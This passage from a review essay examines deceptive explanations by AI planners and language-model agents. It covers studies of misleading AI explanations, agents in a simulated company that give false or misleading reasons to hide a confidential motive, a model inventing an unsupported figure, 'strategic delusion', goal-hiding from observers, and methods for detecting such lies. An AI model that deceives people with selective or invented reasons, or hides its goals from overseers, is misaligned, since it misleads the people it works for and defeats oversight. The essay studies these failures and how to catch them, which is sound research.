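Adding the reason therefore made the effect a little under 50% larger than that of the verdict alone. These figures appear to compare wrong verdicts with correct ones, because the regression has no condition without feedback. If so, part of the effect comes from people not receiving a correct verdict, rather than from believing a wrong one.

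Danry and colleagues also claim that deceptive explanations are more convincing than honest ones. People's ratings changed more after a deceptive explanation, by an extra 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. But this may only be because ratings had more room to move in the deceptive direction. Someone who already gives a true headline 4 out of 5 can go up by one point after an honest explanation and down by three after a deceptive one. The researchers also hadn't registered this comparison in advance.

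Bad reasoning made the deceptive explanations less effective. Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict is right. The bus tour explanation seems invalid, since an organization could run such a tour without ever announcing an "Abort-a-Palooza". People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation was invalid (p = 0.02, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time). One sentence in the paper calls this an increase, but the negative coefficient and the section's heading both indicate a decrease. The difference is about as large as the 0.32 points that a reason added on average, so a badly reasoned explanation may add little to a verdict given without a reason. For true headlines, validity had no clear effect (p = 0.13).

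Participants who did well on a test of careful thinking, which measured whether they resisted the first answer that came to mind, were about as easily misled as the others. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic of a false headline believed it slightly more after reading a deceptive explanation. Because they rated their own knowledge, this may reflect overconfidence more than expertise.

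All these results come from the headlines. The trivia items may be less reliable, because the paper's sample item is mislabeled. The paper lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and counts the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. The mistake may affect only the illustration.

### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

People can also trust a wrong answer because the explanation is convincing and they can't easily check it. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, gave 205 people 40 exam-style questions each, on subjects from medicine to law. Every question came with an AI system's answer and a short explanation supporting it. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated how much they trusted each answer, from 1 to 7, and said what they based their rating on.

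Participants said they had relied on the explanation about 65% of the time, whether the answer was right or wrong. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.253). When participants said they had relied on what they already knew, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

Participants gave their reasons after seeing the answer, so those reasons don't establish that a convincing explanation stops people from noticing mistakes. Someone who spots a mistake will naturally credit their own knowledge, while someone who misses it may have little to cite except the explanation. Sorting the ratings by these reasons could therefore make it look as if knowledge protects people and explanations mislead them, even if the explanations changed nobody's mind.

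The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much people would have trusted the same wrong answers without them. Across all the ratings, participants trusted right answers about 0.37 points more than wrong ones. Trust in the two kinds of answer was nearly identical only in the ratings that people attributed to the explanation, but Fan and colleagues describe it as nearly identical without that qualification.

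The averages varied a lot by difficulty and subject:

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Hard | 4.73 | about 4.5 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |

People trusted wrong answers clearly less than right ones on easy questions, but slightly more on hard ones. The result for medicine and health is the most worrying, because people often can't check an answer in those areas and a mistake can do real harm.

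Fan and colleagues suggest that participants could follow and criticize an argument in subjects that depend on reasoning, but had to accept factual claims without checking them. This explanation fits the results for mathematics, but politics and history also involve many factual claims, and participants distrusted wrong answers most in those subjects. They may simply have known more about history than about medicine. The smaller differences are also less certain than they look, because the analysis treats about 8,200 ratings as independent even though each person gave 40 of them.

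Average trust fell from about 4.9 to 4.5 during the study, so a long run of mostly wrong answers made people only a little more wary. Fan and colleagues also found that after a participant had rated ten answers in a row 3 or lower, average trust in the next answer was close to 2. They interpret this as trust falling each time people catch a bad answer. But people who give ten low ratings in a row probably tend to give low ratings, and might well have rated the next answer low even if the earlier ones hadn't reduced their trust.

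Trust ratings also don't measure what people would do with an answer. Someone who rates their trust in an answer at 4.5 out of 7 might act on it or might check it first. Fan and colleagues add that their participants were not professionals, who have more at stake and may respond differently.

### Accepting wrong exam answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked 125 people to decide whether each answer was correct. One group saw no explanation. The questions came from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they knew enough science and mathematics to follow an explanation but probably not enough to check the answer themselves. Kambhampati also co-wrote the papers on lying robots.

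Each participant judged eight answers, of which four were right and four wrong. They earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment, which gave them a reason to read carefully. Four of the questions were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the rest at random from a larger set. There were five groups of 25:

- One group saw only the answer.
- One also saw the reasoning trace, which is the text that the model DeepSeek R1 had generated on its way to the answer.
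- One saw a summary of that trace.
- One saw a one-sided explanation, written afterwards by another model, of why the answer was correct.
- One saw arguments both for and against the answer, also written afterwards.

The results were:

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
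| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

(The figures for correct judgments come from the paper's appendix, because they match the acceptance rates better than those in the main text.)

No group did well. Guessing would give four correct judgments out of eight, and even the best groups averaged fewer than five.

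Of the explanations here, one-sided ones are the most like a robot defending its own plan. They raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%, and acceptance of right answers by nearly 14 percentage points. Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by about as much but barely changed acceptance of wrong ones.

### The false-trust measure

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

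false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

Because there were equal numbers of right and wrong answers, false trust is the acceptance rate for wrong answers divided by the sum of the acceptance rates for wrong and right answers. For the group with no explanation, it is 54.2 ÷ (54.2 + 60.4), or 47.3%. For one-sided explanations, it is 58.0 ÷ (58.0 + 74.0), or 43.9%. False trust was lower with one-sided explanations, even though people accepted more wrong answers, because they also accepted many more right ones.

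The measure is useful to someone who has already accepted an answer and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. It is less useful for judging whether an explanation misleads people, because it also depends on how often the AI system is right. If the system were right 90% of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates, false trust would be about 9% with no explanation and 8% with a one-sided one, even though people would be just as bad at recognizing a wrong answer.

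Palod and colleagues found that false trust, by their own measure, was highest among participants given no explanation. Yet they write in their introduction that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations "significantly increased false trust" compared with no explanation. They acknowledge the result in a footnote and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge. But they recruited all five groups in the same way and assigned people at random, so limited knowledge can't easily explain why false trust was higher in one group.

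Palod and colleagues also say that only arguments for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table doesn't support this either. People who saw the reasoning trace judged correctly just as often as those who saw arguments for and against. People who saw the summary accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people with no explanation, which they say happened only with arguments for and against.

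In their significance tests, Palod and colleagues compared each group only with the one that saw both sides. The odds of accepting a wrong answer (the chance of accepting it divided by the chance of rejecting it) were 1.73 times as high with a one-sided explanation (p = 0.017). None of the other differences in acceptance of wrong answers was significant. The one significant difference is also uncertain, because they made four such comparisons, and a strict correction for that would require p to be below 0.0125. The 95% interval they report for Cohen's h, a simpler measure of the same difference, includes zero.

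They never test one-sided explanations against no explanation, the comparison that would show whether such explanations mislead people. Each group made only about a hundred judgments of wrong answers, so by a rough calculation the 3.8-point rise has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. One-sided explanations could therefore have misled people quite often, had no effect, or even helped them reject wrong answers.

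Other research makes a harmful effect more plausible. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people agree with an AI system more often, whether or not it was right. They also cite Sunnie Kim and colleagues, who found that explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while showing sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

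### The explanations people found helpful

After each question, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI system reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, 72% of the arguments for and against, 64% of the summaries and 57% of the reasoning traces. A different model wrote the one-sided explanations from only the question and the answer, so the explanations that participants rated highest were not based on how the AI system had reached its answer.

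People judged answers less accurately when they found the reasoning trace helpful. They accepted 87% of those answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Palod and colleagues point out that most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace was a useful warning. Rewriting every trace to read smoothly might remove that warning.

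These ratings give some support to the warning in Chakraborti and colleagues' 2020 survey that a planner trained on people's reactions may satisfy people without telling them the truth.

### Arguments for and against

People who heard both sides accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group. They accepted 57.3% of answers overall, the same share as people given no explanation, so they weren't simply more suspicious. More of the answers they accepted were right, and they made significantly more correct judgments than people given no explanation (p = 0.032). Palod and colleagues compare the method to peer review, in which reviewers list a paper's strengths and weaknesses and someone else decides.

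The arguments against the AI system's answer didn't have to be good. In the paper's example, the answer is right, and the reasons for doubting it are mostly mistakes that someone could make in the calculation, such as getting a sign wrong. Nothing suggests that the system made any of them. A reader who knows little mathematics might find these doubts as convincing as the solution.

The benefit may also depend on what people already know. Among participants who thought they could solve a question given more time, 64% of judgments were correct with arguments on both sides and 47% with no explanation. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, 62% were correct with arguments on both sides and 80% with no explanation. Palod and colleagues don't test these differences, and they chose participants who would find the questions hard, so few answers can have been known immediately. Still,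 giving people reasons to doubt an answer could do harm when they are already right.

### From answers to plans

The three experiments differ in whether anyone meant to deceive. Danry and colleagues deliberately produced deceptive explanations, and Fan and colleagues attached persuasive ones to answers they knew were wrong. Both resemble the persuasion process, in which an agent looks for whatever will make a plan acceptable. In the exam study, the wrong answers were a model's real mistakes, and a second model wrote arguments for them because it was instructed to explain why each answer was correct. That is more like a robot justifying a plan based on a faulty sensor reading. The lack of intent might explain why its one-sided explanations had so little effect on acceptance of wrong answers, but the tasks, models and scales also differed.

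People also start with different beliefs about plans than about exam questions or headlines. Most participants in the exam study had no answer of their own. Someone who asks a robot why it took route C usually expected another route and has a reason for preferring it, so the explanation has to change their mind. The headline study is closer to this situation because participants rated each headline before seeing the verdict, and the deceptive reasons had a clear effect. The exam results may therefore understate how well a false explanation could persuade people to accept a plan that looks wrong.

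People are unlikely to detect a planner's misleading explanation by looking for bad logic, because the planner's search has already checked that the conclusion follows from what the robot said and what the person believed. Someone who carefully checks the reasoning behind "There is no door" will find no error in it.

The facts behind a plan are also harder to check. A good enough student can work out an exam answer from the question alone, but someone outside the building can't work out whether there is rubble in the doorway, however skilled they are. People in that position are like the participants who faced hard questions and trusted wrong answers as much as right ones. However, they may discover that an explanation is false by acting on it, whereas participants in these experiments made their judgment and moved on to the next question.

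A robot could also give arguments for and against its plan. In the running example, it might say that rubble blocks the routes through the door, but a wall has collapsed and the way through the gap looks shorter on the map. The person would then learn about route D and could ask why the robot hadn't taken it. But a robot that chooses its statements for their effect could choose a weak argument against its plan, and refuting it would make the plan look better.

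None of these experiments isolates the effect of a true but partial explanation. The bus tour example may come close, if there really was a tour, but Danry and colleagues don't report separate results for explanations that contain only true statements. So the experiments don't show whether people would catch a robot that justifies route B by truthfully mentioning heap x. Checking both the statement and the reasoning would reveal nothing wrong in that case.

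## Plan explanations written by language models

The planners described so far work from two written models, their own (M^R) and an estimate of the person's. Anyone who can read M^R can check whether an explanation contradicts it. Newer systems do without one or both of these models. Some learn from people's reactions which statements are likely to satisfy a listener. Others generate explanations with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce plausible writing.

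### Learning what people will accept

Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, replace the mental model with predictions about what people will find odd. Their example is a warehouse robot that carries boxes to a chute and sometimes makes a detour to a docking station. A new employee may not know that the robot recharges there, or that fragile boxes have to go there for inspection. The robot can't tell which fact the employee is missing, so it learns from other people with similar knowledge:

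1. The designer writes a list of messages about the robot's task.
2. People read some of the messages, watch the robot work and mark the moves that make no sense to them.
3. A learning program uses their answers to build a function L, which predicts whether someone who has read a given set of messages will accept a given move.
4. The robot picks the set of messages E that minimizes

cost(E) + α × Σ [1 − L(m, E)]

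The sum covers every move m that the person saw, and L(m, E) is 1 if the program predicts acceptance and 0 otherwise. With a larger α, the robot will say more to clear up each remaining puzzle.

In a test with 45 people recruited online, the robot had a full battery and took a fragile box to the station. Sreedharan and colleagues dropped seven people who had found nothing odd before hearing any explanation, and trained a simple program on the answers of the other 38. It scored 0.935 on answers held back from training. The paper doesn't give the proportion of moves that people accepted, and if they accepted most of them, a program that always predicted acceptance would also score well.

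The program predicted that one message, that fragile boxes need inspection at the station, would be enough to justify the detour, because people would infer that this box was fragile. Leaving that fact out makes the explanation shorter than the MCE. But people's answers show only that the detour no longer puzzles them, not that they understand it. If the box were sturdy and the robot had gone to the station for some other reason, the same true message would probably still satisfy them, and they would wrongly believe the box was fragile.

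Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the method does not require the messages to match the facts, and they call its resemblance to lying "rather troubling". The method prompted Chakraborti and colleagues to warn in 2020 about explanations that satisfy people without being true. A designer can still check every message against M^R before putting it on the list, but the search no longer does this, so the truth of the explanation depends on whoever writes the list.

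If the list does contain false messages, the method closely resembles the persuasion process, which searches for any update that makes a given plan look best. Both select statements for acceptance, with no preference for a true statement over a false one that works equally well. The difference is that the designer of the persuasion process deliberately removed the requirement that statements be true, while the designer of the learning version may only have kept the messages that people liked.

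They also differ in what the system can be said to believe. The function L predicts people's reactions and has no belief about whether the box is fragile. Under the traditional definition of lying, a system that only makes such predictions could therefore mislead people without lying.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Belief is even harder to establish for a language model, because it has no written list of facts like M^R. Researchers therefore often assess other properties of its explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) distinguishes two. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing or close to how they would reason, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the system reached its decision.

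A faithful explanation can still be false. If the robot avoids route A because it mistakes a shadow for heap x, its report of rubble on route A is false but faithful, since it gives the robot's actual reason. The explanation "There is no door" is plausible but unfaithful. The explanation {x, y} is faithful in what it includes, but it omits the collapsed wall.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models' explanations of their own answers are highly plausible but may not accurately reflect how the models reached those answers. A language model produces an explanation the same way it produced the answer, without access to any record of that earlier process. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. Language models also tend to agree with the people they are talking to, which makes their explanations more welcome without improving their accuracy.

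Testing for faithfulness is difficult too. Researchers often delete the words that an explanation cites as decisive and check whether the answer changes. But neither outcome reveals much about the original explanation, because a language model may still classify a review as positive after all the positive words are deleted, and it may change its answer because of a missing comma.

Herrewijnen and colleagues see more promise in using language models to put the results of more reliable methods into everyday language. They warn that the model may still read too much into the results, leave things out or invent causes.

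### Putting a planner's results into words

Two recent systems divide the work in this way. One helps a family plan an afternoon, and the other helps scientists plan a rover's route on the Moon:

| Step | Family afternoon | Lunar rover |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the question | language model | language model |
| Compute the answer | the planner finds which activities conflict | the planner chooses a route and estimates its timing |
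| Choose what to mention | language model | language model |
| Write the reply | language model | language model |

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes the family system, in which there isn't time for every activity. The planner looks for conflicts and corrections. A conflict is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, but removing any one of them leaves a set that some plan can achieve. A correction is a set of goals whose removal makes all the others achievable together, where putting any one of the removed goals back would make that impossible. Every correction includes at least one goal from each conflict.

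In one of the examples that Fouilhé and colleagues give the language model to learn from, five conflicts can be resolved by any of four corrections. The family can give up cooking lunch and Alice's outing, or choose one of three other combinations. The reply "You could give up lunch and Alice's outing" is true but partial, while "You have to give up lunch and Alice's outing" is false because the other three combinations would also work. The planner has computed everything correctly, so the error comes entirely from the wording.

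The language model can also misread the question before the planner starts, in which case the planner gives a correct answer to something the person didn't ask. The system reduces this risk by first showing the person its interpretation of the question. When Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand, the language model had interpreted 91 correctly. In some of the other nine cases, it treated a question that needed a new calculation as a follow-up and tried to answer from what it had already received.

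The language model has instructions to use only the conflicts and corrections it receives, but nothing enforces them. The search in model reconciliation, by contrast, can't produce an explanation that breaks the truth constraint.

Fouilhé and colleagues tested the system on 131 people, who had 15 minutes to find the most valuable combination of 19 activities. The activities had 224 conflicts and 313 corrections, so a reply usually had to omit many of them. About half the people chatted with the language model, while the rest chose from fixed questions and got answers from templates. The chat group found the explanations significantly more helpful, but its average score was 20.8 out of 27, compared with 20.5 for the template group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

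The study therefore measured how helpful people found the explanations and how well they did the task, but not whether the explanations were accurate. The researchers say measuring the summaries' correctness was outside the paper's scope. The similar scores suggest that any mistakes did little harm overall, but participants could also discover a mistake easily by submitting a combination of activities and seeing whether the planner accepted it. Mistakes would be harder to discover if checking an explanation required sending a crew into a damaged building.

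### Explaining a rover's route

Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, did measure faithfulness. Their planner chooses three drilling sites and a route between them that the rover should finish within 24 hours. It scores each step of the route as

R = R_event − a × Δt − b × τ²

R_event is a reward for achievements such as drilling at a site or reaching the end point, Δt is the travel time, τ is the share of the time budget used so far, and a and b are weights. The rover's speed is uncertain, so the planner also runs simulations to estimate how often the rover would finish on time.

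The language model decides which calculations to run, looks things up in mission documents and writes the reply. Its instructions require every factual claim to come from a calculation, a document or the user's question. They also require it to use the scientists' vocabulary and forbid it to mention reward functions or simulated futures. These wording rules make the replies easier to read, but they also mean that when a user asks why the planner took a route, the language model can't just say that the route scored highest. It has to turn that into a reason about ice or time, and when no such reason exists, it may make up one that sounds right.

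The researchers put 115 questions to four versions of the assistant. A second language model then judged what share of the factual claims the data supported, and how well each reply used the mission's vocabulary:

| What the assistant had | Claims supported | Vocabulary score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 26.7% | 79.2 |
| Instructions | 56.1% | 64.3 |
| Instructions and planning tools | 72.6% | 68.5 |
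| Instructions, tools and documents | 90.9% | 75.8 |

The version with the fewest supported claims had the best vocabulary score. Ho and colleagues explain that it scored well because it could only repeat terms from the question. Still, the result shows that an answer can sound right to a specialist even when it has very little support.

The rise from 72.6% to 90.9% is the more useful comparison, because it shows that documents help even an assistant that can already run the planner. The headline comparison, 90.9% against 26.7%, is not very informative, because the weakest version had no access to the plan it was describing.

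Many answers could also be misleading despite the 90.9% figure. The abstract describes it as the share of faithful responses, but the paper defines it as the share of supported claims. If each answer made five claims and the errors were spread at random, about 38% of answers would contain at least one unsupported claim. The assistant ran all the calculations an expert would have expected, with the right settings, for only 46.8% of questions. Other calculations can sometimes give the right answer, but an assistant that ran the planner with the wrong start time could describe the result faithfully and still mislead the scientist.

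These results are for GPT-5.4, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. With the roles reversed, GPT-5.4 judged only 65.3% of Claude's claims to be supported. But when the researchers checked 50 responses by hand, GPT-5.4's judgments matched theirs only half the time, slightly worse than chance given how common each label was, while Claude's matched 87.8% of the time. The lower score is therefore poor evidence that Claude was less faithful, although the paper does give a clear example of a false claim by Claude. When asked how much time was to spare, Claude added that one section of the route contributed 1.4 hours of it, a figure that no calculation had produced.

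The assistant answered questions about a single fact consistently, but sometimes gave inconsistent answers about how or why the planner did something. The planner chooses possible drilling sites using a weighted sum of the expected value of the ice and the uncertainty about it. Depending on how the user phrased the question, the assistant gave the correct formula or said that uncertainty was only a tiebreaker. Ho and colleagues attribute most of the unsupported answers to gaps in the documents. If they are right, the language model is least reliable where the scientists have no other written explanation to consult.

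The study did not have any scientists use the assistant, so it provides no evidence on whether the explanations helped anyone understand a route or spot a bad one.

### Agents that hide the real reason

In both of these systems, someone can still compare the explanation with the planner's results. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) studies agents in which a language model both makes the choice and explains it. The paper simulates a company where four employees let their personal AI agents divide up two tasks. Alice and Carol are data scientists, and one of them has to work with Bob on the first task. Both are much better prepared for that task than for the other one, but both have told colleagues in confidence that they avoid Bob because he has repeatedly harassed them.

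Each agent could read its employee's messages, including these. The researchers told it to handle the matter without waiting for approval and not to reveal anything its employee had said in private. Another agent chaired the discussion and kept asking for concrete reasons. An agent that wanted to keep its employee away from Bob could give a false or misleading reason, reveal the real one, refuse to give any, or give in.

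The main results cover 140 agents running on seven language models. Five chose the task that suited their employee's skills. The other 135 tried to avoid Bob:

| How the agent defended its choice | Agents |
|---|---|
| A false claim that its written reasoning had already called false or unverified | 20 |
| A false claim without that admission, after reading the fact that contradicted it | 21 |
| A true but misleading reason | 66 |
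| No deception | 28 |

When agents gave misleading reasons, they cited true facts in place of the real motive. One agent explained that Alice had done the first kind of work twice before and wanted to go deeper into something else. Most of the false claims exaggerated something real, such as past projects, and only eight were entirely made up. In one of these, an agent claimed that Alice knew about the second task from preparing for a steering group the week before, but she hadn't prepared for one.

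These rates come from a single scenario, which Taraz and colleagues designed to make honesty, confidentiality and success conflict, so they don't show how often agents would deceive people in ordinary work. Language models did most of the labeling, though people reviewed every case labeled as deceptive. Only other agents heard the reasons, so the study can't show whether human colleagues would have believed them.

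### Invented reasons and the planner's white lie

Chakraborti and Kambhampati argued in 2019 that an agent lies only if someone explicitly programs it to. That was true of their planner but not of these agents. Nobody told them to deceive anyone, or even to avoid Bob. They took the goal of avoiding Bob from private messages and then looked for reasons that others might accept, much as the persuasion process does for a plan.

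The reasons also resemble the planner's two kinds of lie. An agent that claims experience Alice doesn't have adds a false fact, as the robot does when it reports rubble in the doorway. In one run, Carol's agent denied a known fact, as the lie "There is no door" does, by saying she had no experience of the first kind of work, although she had written that she did it from start to finish.

The agents had a better excuse than the robot, though, because they could tell the truth only by breaking a confidence about harassment, whereas the robot needed just one more sentence. In its reasoning, one agent called its scheduling excuse "a bit of a white lie" in Alice's interest. But the agents could also have declined to explain, as most of the 28 that didn't deceive anyone did. In a separate test, one Claude Opus 5 agent refused to "manufacture a reason" for preferring its employee.

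A false claim could also have harmed Alice, the person it was meant to protect. She had written that she would fail to deliver the second task in two weeks if she had to do all the data science. Her agent might have kept her away from Bob by promising work she couldn't do.

The planner's lie must make the plan look best in the estimated model of the listener. The agents did not check for this, and the reasons they gave rarely resolved their disagreements. Both agents wanted the second task in 65 of the 70 runs, and only 11 of those 65 runs ended with both tasks properly staffed.

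The agents' beliefs are also harder to establish than the planner's, since M^R still contains a door when the planner denies there is one. Of the 20 agents whose reasoning had admitted the problem with a false claim, 18 found reasons to dismiss the doubt before sending the message, and 12 of those ended up treating the claim as true. Even the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Taraz and colleagues therefore define deception by what an agent does, without requiring intent.

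Telling the agents to keep secrets made more of them deceive someone. Without a confidentiality instruction, 71% revealed that their employee was avoiding Bob, and 38% deceived nobody. With the standard instruction, 29% revealed it and 20% deceived nobody. A stricter instruction cut disclosure to 1%, but the share that deceived nobody stayed at about 20%.

In a test with 100 agents, about 30% made false claims whether or not their instructions included "never lie on Alice's behalf". With that instruction, 16 agents made a false claim without first stating in their reasoning that it was false, compared with 9 agents without the instruction, although these numbers are small.

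Another experiment produced a kind of deception that the planner's search doesn't include. A colleague asked Alice for a meeting at 4 p.m., and Bob then proposed the same time for his task. GPT-5.6 Sol's agent treated the colleague's meeting as fixed and cited it to refuse Bob's task in 8 of 10 runs. When Alice had no wish to avoid Bob, agents usually asked to move the colleague's meeting instead. An agent that accepted the meeting and then cited it made its excuse true, so checking Alice's calendar would have confirmed it.

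## How a false or partial explanation can be caught

Anyone who checked Alice's calendar would have found the meeting her agent cited, but not why the agent had kept it. People who doubt a planner's explanation can make the same mistake, most easily by checking the plan.

### Checking the plan

A plan validator is a program that tests whether a plan is valid in a given model by working through it step by step. It checks each action's conditions in the current state s, then works out the next state. In the standard definition, which Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020), in *RADAR-X*, also use, the action deletes some facts and adds others:

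s′ = (s \ deleted facts) ∪ added facts

Suppose the robot has said, "There is no door," and someone runs a validator on route C. C doesn't use the door, so every step works and the robot reaches the pool at a cost of 9. But C passes in the other models too:

| Model | Is C valid? | Cost of C | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's, before the lie | yes | 9 | A, at 4 |
| The person's, after the lie | yes | 9 | none |
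| M^R | yes | 9 | A, at 14 |

The plan's result is the same whether or not the person believes the lie, so it is not evidence that the explanation is true. Checking that the plan is optimal in the person's updated model doesn't help either, because the robot chose the lie to pass that check.

A validator is more useful on the route that the explanation ruled out. In M^R, route A is valid and goes through the door that the robot said wasn't there. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a tool, D3WA+, that runs this kind of check for designers of automated conversations. The designer enters the sequence they expected, and the tool shows the step at which the sequence fails.

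This doesn't always expose a lie. If the robot says there is rubble in the doorway, the person thinks route A costs 14. The route also costs 14 in M^R, because of heap x, so someone who compared only those two figures would find nothing wrong.

### Checking the facts against the agent's model

If M^R is open to inspection, an inspector can test the statements directly. Let E⁺ be the facts an update adds and E⁻ the facts it removes. The update is true to the agent if

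E⁺ ⊆ M^R and E⁻ ∩ M^R = ∅

In other words, M^R must contain everything the update adds and nothing it removes.

| Explanation | Change to the person's model | Does M^R contain the fact? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There is no door" | removes the door | yes | fails |
| "There is rubble in the doorway" | adds rubble in the doorway | no | fails |
| {x, y} | adds heaps x and y | yes, both | passes |

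This check is the truth constraint from the original search, applied by an outside inspector. It takes one lookup per fact and no planning, so an inspector could check thousands of explanations. It also works however the designer wrote the model. If M^R lists clear doorways instead of heaps of rubble, the lie about the doorway removes a fact that M^R contains, so the check still catches it.

The test assumes that the agent treats anything missing from M^R as false. But if the robot hasn't been down a corridor, a heap may be missing from M^R only because the robot doesn't know whether it is there. Chakraborti and colleagues suggested in 2017 that when the truth is unknown, an explanation might have to account for several possible models and their probabilities. An inspector would then have to ask how likely the agent thought a fact was when it stated it.

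The explanation also has to be a list of facts. If a language model has put it into ordinary sentences, someone has to translate those sentences back into facts before comparing them with M^R.

A bad plan can pass this test. When the robot justifies route B by mentioning heap x, its statement matches M^R. To catch the bad plan, the inspector has to find the lowest-cost plan in M^R and notice that B costs 25 while C costs 9.

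### Revealing what the agent left out

An inspector can find out what the agent has withheld by listing the differences that remain between the person's updated model and M^R. After the explanation {x, y}, these are heap z and the collapsed wall, and after {x, z}, they are heap y and the wall. Both explanations leave out two facts, so the list alone doesn't show whether the person accepts the plan only because they don't know those facts.

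The inspector can test this by adding the missing facts to the person's model in every combination and checking whether C stays optimal each time. Adding them all at once isn't enough, because that turns the person's model into M^R, where C is the best route anyway. The explanation {x, y} fails because D looks better when the inspector reveals only the wall, while {x, z}, the MME, passes.

If there are n differences and the agent has mentioned k of them, there are 2^(n−k) combinations of the rest, and the inspector must solve a planning problem optimally for each. With 20 differences and two mentioned, that is 262,144 problems, which would take about three days at one second each. The inspector can reject an explanation after one failure but must try every combination before approving it.

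In the running example, the inspector can take a shortcut and reveal only the facts that favor each rival route. For D, the inspector reveals the wall but not heap z. Checking all three rivals then takes only three calculations. Most planning problems have far too many rival plans for this to work.

The inspector also needs to know what the person believes. Using the robot's estimate of those beliefs would repeat any mistakes in it, so asking the person would be better.

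### When the agent's model is wrong or incomplete

These tests compare an explanation with M^R, so they can't catch a mistake in M^R. If the robot has mistaken a shadow for heap x, its report of the heap passes the tests.

*Truthful AI* describes how a system could exploit this through what it calls strategic delusion. If a system gains from making a false statement but may state only what it believes, it has an incentive to believe the falsehood. The robot could delete the door from M^R and then truthfully report its belief that there is no door. The deletion would not worsen its performance on this task, because C is the best route with or without the door. The paper adds that a developer might even make such beliefs temporary. An inspector could guard against this by keeping a copy of M^R from before the robot planned, but the copy would not help if the door was missing from the start.

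The disclosed model may also leave out the agent's real goal. The robot that wants to relax by the pool could disclose a model in which its goal is to photograph the pool. An inspector who reran the planner on that model would get route C, which is also the best route for relaxing.

Sreedharan and colleagues discuss the same problem for a robot that is hiding its goal from an adversary. An adversary who has the robot's planning algorithm can run it with each possible goal and see which one reproduces the observed behavior. To prevent this, the robot can choose a set of k goals that includes the real one, pick one of them at random, and plan for that goal. It then carries out a plan that achieves its real goal but looks the same to the adversary as the plan for the randomly picked goal. If the goals are independent, the adversary has at most a 1/k chance of identifying the real one.

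This method relies on the adversary's imperfect view of the robot's actions. An adversary who can see everything may eventually work out the goal, for example if the robot stays by the pool after taking its photograph.

### Looking at the world

Most people who receive an explanation have no access to M^R, but they may be able to check the explanation against the world. The person outside the building could send someone to look for the door, or ask the robot for a photograph of the doorway.

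*Truthful AI* recommends judging systems by whether their statements are true, because it is hard to establish what most AI systems believe. For a planner, checking honesty may be the easier task. Its beliefs are in a file, while checking the truth may require a trip into a damaged building. The two checks also catch different failures:

| What the robot does | Compare the statement with M^R | Reveal the other differences | Look at what the robot described |
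|---|---|---|---|
| Denies that the door exists | caught | caught | caught |
| Reports {x, z}, but x is a shadow | missed | missed | caught |
| Reports rubble in a doorway it believes is clear, but some has fallen there | caught | caught | missed |
| Reports {x, y} and doesn't mention the wall | missed | caught | missed |
| Reports x to justify route B | missed | caught | missed |

An inspector can test honesty by comparing the planner's statements with M^R, and truthfulness by looking at the building. Neither standard covers withholding information. *Truthful AI* recommends a narrow kind of truthfulness that almost never requires a system to volunteer information. The paper also describes a broader kind, which rules out using true statements to mislead people, but calls it too vague for a precise standard. At least part of it can be made precise for a planner, because an inspector can test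 whether the person would reject the plan after learning another true fact.

### Asking further questions

Another check in *Truthful AI* is to ask a system whether its earlier statement was misleading. When the statement explains a plan, the wording of the question matters. If the person asks, "Would I still choose this route if I knew everything you know?", an honest robot that had used heap x to justify route B would have to say no. If it had instead used {x, y} to justify route C, it could honestly say yes, because C is the best route.

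The person could find out about the wall by asking, "Is there anything true that would make me prefer another route?" The honest answer is yes after {x, y} and no after {x, z}. A robot willing to lie can answer either question as it likes, but one that states only what it believes might decline to answer, which would be a good reason to investigate further.

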